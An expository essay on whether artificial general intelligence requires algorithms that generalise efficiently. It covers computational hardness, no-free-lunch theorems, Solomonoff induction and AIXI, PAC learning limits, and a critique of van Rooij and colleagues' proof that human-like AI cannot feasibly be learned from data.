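# Does artificial general intelligence require algorithms that generalise efficiently? Computational hardness, heuristics and quantum computing

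## What does it mean to call general intelligence computationally hard?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Researchers have long disagreed about whether general intelligence is computationally hard. Some hold that it is intractable for known methods, meaning solvable in principle but only with resources that grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Others reply that neither minds nor machines ever face such problems in full generality, because shortcuts usually work and the world is fairly orderly.

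Hardness, in the technical sense, is a property of problems, not minds. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay on Pebblebed's company blog, uses this point to argue that complexity theory limits any AI, however clever. The point seems right, but it also means that anyone who wants to call AGI intractable has to say which problem they mean. In complexity theory, a problem is a family of questions of growing size with a definite standard for a correct answer, and "be generally intelligent" does not fit that definition.

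### Running, finding and learning

The claim that general intelligence is computationally hard could refer to at least three tasks. The first is running a generally intelligent program that someone already has, which must turn what it perceives into sensible action fast enough to be useful. The second is finding the program, either by designing it or by training, which is a search through the possible settings of a neural network's adjustable numbers. The third is learning from limited data. The obstacle there may be a lack of information rather than computing power, because if the examples fit two explanations equally well, a faster computer would not help determine which is true.

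Suppose a clerk at a housing office stamps forms "accept" or "refuse". Each form has 100 yes/no boxes. The clerk accepts any applicant who meets at least one of three sets of conditions (for example, has children and no savings; is over 65 and lives alone; or has just lost a home), but nobody has written these sets down. A trainee sees some stamped forms and must predict the stamp on the next one. Applying the clerk's rule takes at most 300 checks of boxes. Working out the rule from the forms takes much more work, and how many forms the trainee needs to see is a separate question.

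Human brains run a general intelligence in real time, so running one is feasible in at least one kind of matter. It is probably feasible on a computer too, unless the brain relies on quantum effects that ordinary computers cannot simulate efficiently. But the existence of human brains doesn't show that finding a design for one is feasible, because every person inherits a brain plan that evolution had already worked out.

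The consequences depend on which of the three is hard. If only running an AGI were hard, no training method would produce a useful one. If only finding one were hard, the first might require more computation than anyone could supply, but a second could be made about as easily as copying a file. If only learning from limited data were hard, machines could master every job with plentiful records but remain poor at jobs that people learn from a few examples.

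### How fast the work grows

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, introduces growth rates with the example of a salad bar. A diner who rates each of 30 ingredients separately and takes the good ones makes 30 judgements. But good ingredients can clash (Stenseke mentions sun-dried tomato on pineapple), so a diner who insists on the best salad has to consider combinations. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, which would take 34 years to consider at one per second.

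Brute-force search tries every candidate in turn. The work here roughly doubles with each new ingredient, so it grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ for n ingredients. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of n, such as n².

| n | n² | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

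Faster hardware does little for the exponential method. On a machine a thousand times faster, it could handle about ten more ingredients in the same time, whereas a method that takes n² steps could handle about 32 times as many. This is why theorists treat "polynomial" as a rough stand-in for "tractable", although a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial and still far too slow to use.

### P, NP and NP-hard

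P is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be slow but checking a finished one takes seconds. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, but nobody knows of one.

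No one has proved whether an efficient algorithm exists for NP-complete problems. This is the P versus NP question, which was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In November, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, a statement analogous to P ≠ NP about computations that only add and multiply. Such computations could be much weaker than ordinary ones, as Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), so a proof that they can't do a task efficiently doesn't rule out an ordinary computer doing it.

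Theorists mostly agree that P ≠ NP but disagree about when a proof will come. Fortnow believes it and expects no proof in his lifetime. Scott Aaronson put his confidence at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), and wrote a day later in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt a proof was not far off.

Whether P equals NP matters less for AGI than one might expect. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. It is also possible that P ≠ NP but existing solvers and neural networks handle the problems people care about well enough.

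### Big inputs, bad inputs and ordinary ones

Both possibilities exist because complexity theory usually measures growth on the worst inputs. A method's growth rate does not determine how much computation it needs on an input of a particular size. An extreme case came in October 2026, when AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) states the hypothesis as the conjecture that Boolean satisfiability (SAT) takes exponential time in the worst case. SAT is the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) handles formulas with n variables in a time that falls below 2ᶜⁿ for large enough n, however small the positive constant c. That time need not be polynomial, and Aaronson's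 confidence in P ≠ NP fell only from 97% to 95%.

This was an upheaval in theory, because many other hardness results had assumed the hypothesis, but it changed nothing in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate where its algorithm starts to do better than exhaustive search. The more favourable of the algorithm's two versions is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the method used in today's practical SAT solvers, even though that method has no comparable guarantee.

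Those solvers show the gap between the worst case, the hardest instances of a problem, and the typical case, the instances that come up in practice. SAT is still NP-hard, but in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow tells a correspondent that people now rarely run into a problem they cannot solve unless they go looking for one.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in dismissing complexity theory as having no practical bearing on what AI or people can do. The underlying logic is correct. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no fast exact method solves every instance, but a solver may still exploit some regularity in the instance at hand, accept an approximate answer, or find a way of not needing the answer. Cryptographers, however, generate keys at random so that the typical instance is hard, and a commenter on the post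 concedes that even a superintelligence may be unable to break some ciphers.

Pebblebed concludes the opposite, that hard problems arise often enough in nature that AIs will be limited by them, just as people are. If so, that is a reason to doubt stories about machines with godlike powers, but a poor reason to doubt AGI, because a limit that applies to both people and machines cannot stop a machine from matching people. A hardness argument against AGI has to show either that people can do something machines cannot, or that nobody could find or train a program that does what people do.

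### Data and computation

Generalisation is performing well on cases not seen in training, which for the trainee in the housing office are the forms the clerk has yet to stamp. Memorising old forms doesn't count. Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and the computational cost of learning is how many steps it takes to get from those examples to a usable rule. The trainee's inductive bias is the assumptions that make them prefer some rules over others that fit the same forms. Suppose the trainee assumes, correctly, that the clerk uses three sets of conditions.

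With that assumption, the trainee needs surprisingly few forms. In each of the three sets, each of the 100 boxes must be ticked, must be blank, or doesn't matter, so there are at most 3³⁰⁰ possible rules. A rule that gets more than one form in ten wrong has a chance below 0.9ᵐ of agreeing with the clerk on m randomly chosen forms, so the chance that at least one such rule fits all m forms is below 3³⁰⁰ × 0.9ᵐ. At about 3,200 forms this falls under 5%, so any three-set rule that fits them all very probably gets at most one form in ten wrong.

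Finding a rule that fits is the difficult part. There are about 10¹⁴³ candidates, and Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in 1988 that this search is NP-hard for rules of this kind. So the trainee's problem needs little data but, as far as anyone knows, an enormous amount of computation in the worst case.

The trainee can avoid searching for the three sets by using more data. The trainee writes down every statement of the form "this box is ticked, or that one is blank, or that other one is ticked", using up to three boxes each, which gives about 1.3 million statements. The trainee then crosses out every statement that is false of some accepted form, and accepts a new form only if all the surviving statements are true of it. This works because picking one condition from each of the clerk's three sets always gives a statement that is true of every accepted form, and a form that fails all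 three sets makes at least one such statement false. The crossing-out takes about three hours at a billion checks a second. But lists of statements can express far more rules than three sets can, so the inductive bias is weaker, and the same guarantee now requires about 8.6 million forms instead of 3,200.

A real trainee would probably do neither and would instead use a heuristic, a method that usually works well but isn't guaranteed to work on every instance. The trainee could look for a combination of boxes that many accepted forms share, call that the first set, put those forms aside and repeat. If the clerk's three sets are reasonably distinct, this may well succeed in an afternoon, even though the problem is NP-hard.

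Some problems need a lot of data and hardly any computation. Suppose the form had only 20 boxes, and the office had drawn lots once to fix the stamp for each of the 1,048,576 possible forms. Learning would then just mean storing stamps and looking them up. One form's stamp gives no clue to any other's, so the trainee could only guess on unseen forms, with even odds of being right. To be right nine times in ten overall, the trainee would need to have seen four fifths of the possible forms, about 840,000, however much computing power was available.

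### Two definitions of AGI

Whether AGI requires algorithms that generalise efficiently depends on what counts as AGI. Under the definition given at the start, a system qualifies if it matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, however it learned to do so. A rival definition, championed by the AI researcher François Chollet, is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Two trainees who predict the clerk's stamps equally well, one after 3,200 forms and the other after 8.6 million, are equal under the first definition but differ greatly under the second.

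If AGI means efficient skill acquisition, then by definition it requires algorithms that generalise efficiently, and the open questions are how much efficiency is enough and whether known methods can supply it. If AGI means performance, whether it requires such algorithms is an empirical question. An inefficient learner could qualify if its makers had enough data and computing power to make up the difference. Even then, some efficiency may be required, because learning an unfamiliar job from a few examples is itself one of the cognitive tasks that people can do.

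## Why can no learner be efficient at everything?

When the housing office drew lots for its stamps, no trainee could predict a stamp they had not seen. In one precise sense, such an office is the average case. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems from the 1990s compare learning methods over every possible way of labelling the inputs, counting each way equally. On average, all methods then do equally well on cases outside the training data. With two possible labels, each method is right half the time.

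Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a version small enough to check by hand. Bowls of oatmeal differ in temperature, colour and smell, with two options for each, so there are eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and must predict whether the other two are tasty. Four possibilities remain: both are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Any prediction will be entirely right in one of these cases, entirely wrong in another, and half right in the other two.

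The same count works for the form with 20 boxes. There are 1,048,576 possible forms and therefore 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible rules for stamping them. After the trainee has seen half the stamps, 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ rules still agree with all of them. For any unseen form, each remaining rule can be paired with another that differs from it on that form alone, so exactly half the remaining rules accept the form and half refuse it. The trainee therefore learns nothing about the unseen forms from over half a million stamps, unless the trainee assumes that some rules are more likely than others.

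Even the standard way of choosing between learning methods depends on such an assumption. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data, tests each candidate method on it and picks the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that does worst. Over all possible problems, the two perform equally well. Scientists prefer cross-validation, but according to Wolpert nobody has formally stated the assumption that would justify this preference.

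Wolpert counts every rule equally to show that anyone who prefers one method is assuming something about which problems will come up, not because he believes that all rules are equally likely in the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that a method working from data alone needs an inductive bias, but they deny that all methods are therefore equivalent. They argue that counting every rule equally is itself a strong assumption, because it amounts to stipulating that past examples carry no information about new ones. Without that assumption, they make a weaker claim, that every method that works from data alone does badly on some problem where another method does well. The other method may always give the same answer, which happens to be right for that problem. The weaker claim is still enough to show that no learner succeeds on every problem where success is possible.

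### The universal learner

If a learner must have a bias, one response is to look for the mildest bias that still allows learning. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a bias in the 1960s. His universal learner considers every computer program that could be producing the data and gives a program of l bits the weight 2⁻ˡ. A 100-bit program therefore starts with about a million times the weight of a 120-bit one. The learner discards each program as soon as its output fails to match the data, and predicts the outcome with the most total weight among the remaining programs. A fuller version also covers processes that involve chance. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the breadth of this scheme by arguing that every physical system we know of is computable.

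This learner needs very little data. The starting weights add up to at most 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another. Each time the learner predicts wrongly, at least half the surviving weight was on programs that have just failed, so the total falls by at least half. After m mistakes it is at most 2⁻ᵐ. But the true program, which is l bits long, never fails, so it keeps its weight of 2⁻ˡ. The learner can therefore make at most l mistakes, however long the data go on. The clerk's three sets of conditions take about 476 bits to write down, plus some fixed instructions for applying them. If that came to 1,000 bits in all, the universal learner would mispredict at most 1,000 stamps.

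But no computer can run this learner. Suppose a program could compute its predictions. A slightly longer program could then run that one and print the opposite of each prediction, so the learner would get every symbol wrong. But the learner should make only finitely many mistakes on the output of any finite program, so no program can compute its predictions. The same construction gives, for any predictor that a computer can run, a computable sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step.

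Approximation is of limited help because some programs run for ever without printing anything more, and no general method can tell these from programs that are just slow. An algorithm can approach the universal learner's probabilities in the limit, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that, for the normalised version, it is not guaranteed to get closer at each step. Anyone who stops the algorithm cannot tell how close its estimates are.

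### AIXI and its price

Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) extended Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action. Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, receives observations and rewards from an unknown environment. Before each action it considers every program that could be running the environment, weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Like Solomonoff's learner, AIXI is not computable, so *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm.

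The claim that AIXI is the best possible agent has weakened over time. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent can earn more reward in one environment without earning less in another. An agent can meet that standard and still do badly on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of driving, where Google's self-driving system would be a much safer choice than AIXI because it starts with knowledge of our environment. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so the standard excludes nothing. They also found that AIXI can misbehave drastically if the programming language used to measure program length is an unlucky choice, whereas for Solomonoff's learner, changing the language only adds a constant to the bound on mistakes.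 *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that AIXI does not consider environments that contain another AIXI.

Hutter designed AIXItl so that a computer could run it in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that use at most t steps per action.

1. During set-up, it goes through every string of a chosen length and checks whether the string is a mathematical proof that some program never overstates the reward it can expect. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than l bits.
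2. Before each action, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. Each program proposes an action and states how much reward it can guarantee. A program that runs out of time gets a stated reward of zero.
3. It takes the action with the highest stated reward, observes what happens, and repeats step 2.

There are about 2ˡ programs to run, so each action takes about t × 2ˡ steps. For l = 1,000 bits, the length of a 125-character text message, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. If every atom in the observable universe had been a computer doing a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang, together they would have completed about 10¹¹⁶ steps. A single action would take roughly 10¹⁸⁵ times as many, even if t were 1. The set-up takes longer still, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

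Critics call AIXItl brute-force search, while defenders reply that it is a self-optimising agent and that AIXI isn't a search procedure. The defenders are right about AIXI, whose definition includes no procedure, but their case is weaker for AIXItl. Hutter's later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl's proofs as the product of "blind exhaustive search" and compares the general approach to monkeys at typewriters. The final choice is not blind, however, because AIXItl compares proven reward estimates and does not have to try each action in the world.

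AIXItl's optimality theorem holds because AIXItl includes every competitor in its list and has about 2ˡ times as much computing time. Some critics claim that the theorem holds only because it assumes problems without any structure, for which nothing beats brute force. It assumes the opposite, since AIXItl evaluates actions by an average that favours simple environments.

The theorem covers only programs within the limits l and t that have a short enough proof that they never overestimate their future reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges that a program might act well yet need an unreasonably long time to justify its actions. The theorem also does not compare AIXItl with rivals that have the same total computing time. It therefore does not prove that AIXItl is smarter than the human brain, or that the brain must be a narrow intelligence, as some of AIXItl's admirers have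 concluded. Most importantly for AGI, t × 2ˡ is the computing time of one particular design, not a minimum for every general agent.

### Levin search and its hidden constant

Leonid Levin had found a similar trade-off in the early 1970s for problems whose answers are quick to check, such as Sudoku. Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives each l-bit program a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. When a program prints a candidate answer, the method checks it and stops if it is right. If some l-bit program would solve the problem in T steps, including the check, Levin search needs at most about 2ˡ × T steps.

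The factor 2ˡ does not grow with the size of the problem, so the running time of Levin search grows no faster than that of the best algorithm, even if nobody has discovered that algorithm. If P = NP, Levin search is already a polynomial-time method for finding solutions to satisfiable formulas. In most cases, however, it is too slow to be useful. If the right program is 30 bits long and takes one second to run, the search can take up to 34 years, and every further bit doubles that time.

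Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to replace this factor with 5, provided that the best program comes with a proof that it is correct and a quickly computable limit on its running time. His method searches for such proofs while it runs. This adds a one-off delay that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Hutter admits that the delay is tremendous.

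In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) suspects that the constant need not be so large. Human brains evolved for jumping around in trees, yet they prove theorems, so he thinks they must contain an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing, with an internal language that wastes very few bits. He calls this just a feeling. Formally, he asks whether every algorithm for a problem such as colouring a graph with three colours can be made ten times faster on infinitely many inputs. Another explanation for human success is that evolution built assumptions suited to this world into the brain, which could then be fast without being anything like universal.

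### Enough data, too much computation

A more modest aim is to learn only rules of a certain kind. Leslie Valiant made this aim precise in 1984 with probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. We first choose a family of rules, such as those with three sets of conditions. For any rule in the family and any distribution of inputs, a PAC learner must very probably produce a prediction rule that is almost always right. The trainee had this kind of guarantee after 3,200 forms. Valiant also required the learner's running time to grow at most polynomially as the inputs get longer and the demands on accuracy and confidence get stricter.

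Fixing the family supplies the inductive bias, so the no-free-lunch theorems are no obstacle here, but learning can still be computationally hard. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that this is true even for a neural network with three units. Two units read the n inputs, and the third combines their outputs. Each unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether any choice of weights makes the network fit a given set of examples is NP-hard.

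So if P ≠ NP, no fast method trains this network perfectly on every set of examples. The result concerns the worst case, an exact fit and a network of fixed shape. Blum and Rivest described a case where switching to a more powerful network makes training easier, much as the long list of statements did for the trainee. Many of today's networks have more adjustable numbers than training examples. They can even fit photographs with randomly assigned labels, so finding a fit is seldom the difficulty in practice.

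Michael Kearns and Valiant ruled out this workaround in 1989 for some families of rules, but they needed a stronger assumption. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Suppose each training example is an encrypted one-bit message paired with that bit. Anyone can make unlimited examples by choosing bits and encrypting them. The rule to be learned is decryption with a fixed key, which a small circuit can carry out. A fast learner that predicted the bit in new messages even slightly better than chance would therefore break the encryption.

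This holds however the learner represents what it has learned, and however large a network it uses, as long as the whole process takes polynomial time. Kearns and Valiant extended the argument to Boolean formulas, to simple machines called finite automata, and to networks of threshold units with a fixed number of layers. Their proof assumes more than P ≠ NP. It assumes that breaking the RSA cipher, or factoring certain products of two large primes, or a related problem, is hard for typical keys and not just for the worst ones. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and a large quantum computer could solve these problems efficiently. Later researchers obtained similar results from problems that are not known to be easy for quantum computers.

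*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also uses RSA as an example of a task that can be learned from little data but may take a great deal of computation to perform. AIXI would need very few examples to learn to decrypt, because the rule has a short description: factor the public key, then apply the standard formula. Following that rule could still take impractically long.

### Is one bias enough for this world?

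Researchers often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to build a special learner for each kind of problem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible ones, and that a single preference for simplicity can serve many fields. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost no possible data set has a description much shorter than itself. For example, at most one in 512 of the possible tables of 1,048,576 stamps has a description even ten bits shorter than the table. The no-free-lunch theorems therefore average over rules that are almost all patternless.

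Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real data are different by using trained networks to compress the labels in standard collections of photographs and in tables from various fields. If a network predicts the labels well, they can be encoded in fewer bits, even after counting the bits needed to describe the network. On most data sets, the labels compressed far more than random labels would be expected to.

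They then tested whether neural networks share the preference. They turned each row of tables on subjects such as flight delays and web page clicks into a small picture, with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition networks on the pictures. These networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related. They still predicted well, although neighbouring pixels in these pictures had no reason to be related. In another test, the language model GPT-3 gave number sequences exponentially lower probabilities as the shortest formula for them got longer, and this bias towards simple sequences was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

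Wolpert had already answered arguments of this type. He says that assuming short programs are more likely is a choice of prior, and that once someone makes that choice, it is no surprise that some learners beat others. This is logically correct, but it doesn't weaken the claim made by Goldblum and colleagues, which is about what the world happens to be like. Public data sets may make the world look tidier than it is, because people build them around problems they expect to be learnable. But the tasks in the definition of AGI are also selected, since they are tasks that people can do.

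The stronger objection comes from cryptography. Decryption with a fixed key is a simple rule by the Kolmogorov measure, but no fast learner can find it if Kearns and Valiant's assumptions hold. So a short description does not guarantee that learning is feasible. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have a related limit because they do a bounded amount of computation on each input, which prevents them from carrying out many simple algorithms that would generalise well. Networks are probably biased towards rules that are both short and quick to apply. Even some of those rules are infeasible to learn, including decryption, which is quick once the key is known.

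Their case against hand-picked learners has a similar weakness. By their calculation, a researcher could choose among 100 million models using 20,000 held-back examples, and the winner's measured error would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. That is enough data, but the researcher would still need the computation to train 100 million models, and they call the procedure impractical themselves. Their experiment with a method that needs less computation is more encouraging. They combined a small image network, which does well on small data sets, with a large one that does well on big data sets, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination did well on both small and big data sets.

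### Where this leaves AGI

The theorems show that learning without assumptions is impossible and that no computable learner can eventually predict every computable sequence correctly. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast learner can learn every rule that fits in a small circuit. People cannot do any of these things either.

An AGI would need a bias that suits the tasks people do about as well as the human bias does. None of these theorems gives a minimum length for a program with such a bias, or a minimum amount of computation for finding one. Some cognitive scientists have tried to fill this gap with a theorem specifically about human-like behaviour.

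## Has anyone proved that human-like AI cannot be learned from data?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers, say they have. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they present a proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition through machine learning is computationally intractable. They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may seem human in casual use but does not match human behaviour even approximately. Their proof establishes a limit on learning in general, but that limit does not appear to apply to learning from people.

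### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof starts with a thought experiment. Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer, wants to build an AGI by machine learning and can use any learning method, present or future, at no cost. The data pair situations with things people did in them, without errors or sampling bias. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. They reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

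They call the formal version AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string of some other fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution D, or Dₙ when the situations are n bits long. From these examples Ingenia must find a program no longer than K bits, where K is the memory available for storing it. The program carries out an algorithm A, and A(s) is what A does in situation s. With probability at least δ(n), the search must produce an algorithm that satisfies

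Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

for situations sampled at random from Dₙ. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of someone who picks behaviours blindly, so ε(n) is the margin by which the algorithm must beat chance. Both δ(n) and ε(n) may be small but must be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large enough.

This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, of which four are human-like in each situation, and n is 100. A behaviour chosen at random would be human-like 0.391% of the time. If ε(n) is 1/n², or 0.01%, Ingenia's algorithm meets the standard by behaving like a person 0.401% of the time.

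### A perfect rule or no rule

The hardness comes from a 2022 theorem by Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. Van Rooij and colleagues restate it as a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives a size limit k and can draw as many examples as it likes, each an n-bit string with a one-bit label. The solver also knows that one of two cases holds:

- In the perfect case, some fast program of at most k bits gets every label right.
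- In the chance case, no program of at most k bits, however slow, is right more than ½ + 2^(−n^(1−c)) of the time, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 10,000 and c is ½, the excess over one half is about 1 in 10³⁰.

The task is to tell the two cases apart. Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, even though the cases are almost as different as they could be. No fast algorithm can do it, even one that makes random choices, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

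Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. They treat each n-bit string as a situation and its label as the only human-like behaviour in that situation, so a random guess is right half the time. They set K equal to k and proceed as follows.

1. Run Ingenia's method on examples from the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which produces a program.
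2. Test the program on fresh examples and record how often it is right.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats one half, and "chance" otherwise.

In the perfect case, each run has a probability of at least δ(n) of producing a program that beats chance by ε(n). In the chance case no such program exists, so a program could score well only by luck in the testing. If δ(n) and ε(n) were both 1/100, then 500 runs, with each resulting program tested on 220,000 fresh examples, would give the right answer more than 99 times in 100. The numbers of runs and tests grow only polynomially with n. The Ingenia theorem is therefore that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for an NP-hard problem, which, on the usual assumptions, does not exist.

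The theorem is compatible with van Rooij's long-defended view that human cognition itself is tractable. The proof allows every candidate program to run in polynomial time, and the program in the perfect case is fast by definition. Only the search for the program is intractable. Similarly, applying the housing clerk's rule took at most 300 checks, but finding it could take an enormous search.

### How much the size limit matters

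Hirahara's hard examples depend on a tight limit on program length. In the perfect case, the rule counts the ones at certain positions in the string and gives the label 1 if the count is odd. Such a rule is easy to learn because, as Hirahara notes, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, finds one that fits the examples. But it is NP-hard to decide whether a rule of this kind can be written as a program much shorter than the plain list of positions.

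That list takes n bits, one for each position, so an engineer with room for n bits and a few fixed instructions could easily learn these rules. Learning them is difficult only if the whole program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation. Real systems are far larger than that. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, while a million-character description of a situation in plain text takes up about 8 million.

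This does not make learning from arbitrary data feasible. Kearns and Valiant's cryptographic argument still applies to learners with as much memory as they can use in polynomial time, but it requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Hirahara explains that nobody has proved that learning is NP-hard for learners with this freedom, and that there are formal obstacles to such a proof.

### Whose behaviour is it?

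A more serious problem concerns the distribution D. In the story about Dr. Ingenia, D describes how people behave, but in step 1 of the proof the examples come from Perfect-vs-Chance and may follow any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method might learn well from human behaviour and fail on these other examples. Such a method could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof would not reach its contradiction.

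The appendix to the original proof avoids this gap by requiring Ingenia's method to work "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the reasoning is sound, but AI-by-Learning then means learning any efficiently computable rule from examples. As Guerzhoy says, researchers have known since Valiant's work in the 1980s that this is infeasible. In the housing office example, no trainee can quickly learn the rule of every possible office, but the rule of one particular office may still be easy to learn.

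Nothing in the formal problem refers to people, so Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The same mathematics would then make this task intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example: deciding whether the average brightness of a picture is above or below the middle of the scale. A computer can easily learn to do this for pictures of any size, but the same substitution would "prove" that it cannot. This example avoids the possible objection that ImageNet is a fixed set of pictures, whereas intractability concerns what happens as situations grow.

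Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular SAT formula intractable because SAT in general is NP-hard. The formula might belong to 2-SAT, where each condition involves at most two variables, such as "x is true or y is false". If a solver guesses that x is false, then y must be false too, which may determine other variables in turn. If this chain ends in a contradiction, the solver tries the opposite guess. Otherwise, it can keep those values and never has to revisit them, so 2-SAT takes only polynomial time. Human behaviour might similarly be an easy case of a hard problem, or it might be a hard case, and the theorem doesn't establish which.

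Worst-case intractability is a property of a family of cases, not of any single case. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some algorithm generates human behaviour. A learning method that ignored its data and always printed that algorithm would complete Ingenia's task for human behaviour at once, given enough memory to store the algorithm. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but the theorem doesn't estimate how hard it would be to write, or how hard it would be to find a more ordinary method whose inductive bias happens to suit human behaviour.

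According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij stresses that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, which excludes some of the wilder possibilities. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is far too weak because it still allows distributions in which people routinely produce ungrammatical strings of symbols that no real person would utter. It also allows behaviour that follows a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input and is very hard to reverse.

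For the same reason, the theorem does not provide the intended lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. It makes Ingenia's task easier by supplying perfect data, but harder by requiring success on distributions that have nothing to do with people. Nobody has shown that, with both changes, Ingenia's task is easier than the real one.

### What the theorem would imply about existing systems

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that existing AI systems must fall short of even the theorem's low standard, because companies built them in a feasible amount of time. This is hard to believe. A random string of 1,000 characters is almost never a sensible answer to a question about train times, so a chatbot that answered sensibly once in a hundred attempts would beat blind choice by about one percentage point. That margin is at least 1/n when the question's length, n, is 100 bits or more, and today's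 chatbots do far better.

Van Rooij and colleagues reply that AI systems look human only in lenient tests, and that their performance cannot scale up to situations of real-world complexity. Stricter tests do often reveal differences between AI systems and people, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still do much better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues also predict that AI systems will remain wrong in exponentially many situations. There are 2ⁿ situations of n bits, so this would be true even of a system that was wrong in only one situation in a million.

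Their theorem also gives no running times, because NP-hardness does not determine how long a method takes at a particular n, or even whether the time grows exponentially.

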